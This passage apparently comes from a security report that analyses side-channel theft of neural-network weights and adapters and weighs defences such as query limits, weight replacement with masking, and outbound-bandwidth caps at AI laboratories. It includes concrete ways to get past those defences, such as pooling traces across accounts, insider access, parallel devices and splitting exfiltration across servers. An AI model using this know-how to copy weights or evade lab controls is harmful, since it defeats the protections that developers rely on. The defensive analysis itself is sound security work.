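bits per second, for the standard kind of noise known as Gaussian. The formula doesn't depend on which part of the chip produced the signal. Take a bandwidth of 2 MHz, as in *Kraken*'s recordings, and a signal with a thousandth of the noise power. The limit is about 2,900 bits per second, or 250 million a day. That is enough for an adapter with a million 16-bit weights in under two hours, even though real attacks come nowhere near it. To get down to the 10,000 bits a day of the earlier example, the signal would have to be about 25 million times weaker than the noise. The defender would also have to cover every frequency and every cable, and ensure that nobody brought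 an antenna inside the shield.

That last condition depends on locks, guards and inspections. Close-up attacks leave some physical signs. The *BarraCUDA* team removed the heatsinks from their boards, and Kurian and colleagues replaced the cooling fan with an external one. Horvath and colleagues warn that a large graphics card could overheat and shut down without its heatsink, so an unexplained rise in temperature might alert an operator. Physical security and these warning signs don't help when the attacker owns the device.

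### Limits on queries

A limit on queries slows an attacker who has to supply the inputs. The limit should count tokens, because a language model runs once for each token it generates. If an attack takes 300,000 traces and each answer has 500 tokens, the attacker needs only 600 queries and could finish within a day under a limit of 1,000 queries a day. A long prompt also makes the model use each weight more times within a single run.

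A device in the attacker's possession has to enforce the limit on inferences itself, and normal use may already involve too many. A camera that analyses 30 frames per second runs its model 2.6 million times a day, close to the 3 million runs in *BarraCUDA*.

Per-user limits fail when the attacker can combine traces from several users' queries. For correlation analysis, the attacker must know the input for each trace, but it doesn't matter who sent it. An attacker can open many accounts or share recordings with other customers. Someone who can read customers' prompts, such as a dishonest employee of the provider, can use all the traffic without sending any queries. If the attacker can't learn other users' inputs, those users' traces are of little use for correlation analysis, and the limit still helps somewhat. The limit has no effect on attacks that recover the architecture from a recording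 without knowing the input.

### Replacing weights

Replacing the weights forces an attacker to restart an unfinished attack, if the new weights differ enough from the old ones. The longest recording for *BarraCUDA* took ten days, so weekly replacement would have interrupted it, but an attacker with ten identical devices could finish in a day.

Replacing the adapter works better in combination with masking. With a correlation of 0.01 per share, an attacker needs 2.5 billion traces to defeat two-share masking, which would take more than two years to collect at 3 million a day. An adapter replaced every few months would then be out of use well before the attacker had enough traces. This assumes that the shares leak independently and that the attacker can't average many uses within one run.

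A stolen adapter still works after it has been replaced, whereas an expired session key is usually worthless for starting a new session. Replacing an adapter therefore protects only the weights that the attacker hasn't yet recovered. If the new adapter is only slightly different, traces from the old one also help the attacker recover the new weights, because most of the guesses based on them are still nearly right.

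### Limits on outbound bandwidth

Some AI laboratories also limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold their weights, relying on the model's large size to make copying it slow. The server in the earlier batching example held 8 billion 16-bit weights, or 16 gigabytes, and generated 3,200 tokens per second. At four bytes per token, its answers needed only 12,800 bytes per second.

| What the thief copies | 10-gigabit connection, no limit | Limit of 12,800 bytes per second |
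|---|---|---|
| Whole model, 16 GB | 13 seconds | 14 days |
| Adapter with about a million weights, 2 MB | 0.002 seconds | 3 minutes |

If the thief can use only 1% of the allowance without disturbing customers, stealing the whole model takes about four years. The limit has to apply to all servers together, because 1,000 servers each using the full allowance to send a different part of the model would finish in about 20 minutes.

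Such a limit bounds bulk copying by any software route that uses the network, including an undiscovered security flaw, because all the data has to pass the same point. It counts only the contents of messages, so the defender also needs to control their timing, which can carry extra bits. In a shared cloud, a co-resident attacker may have a separate outbound connection that the laboratory doesn't control. The limit also doesn't restrict someone recording with an antenna, since they don't use the server's network.
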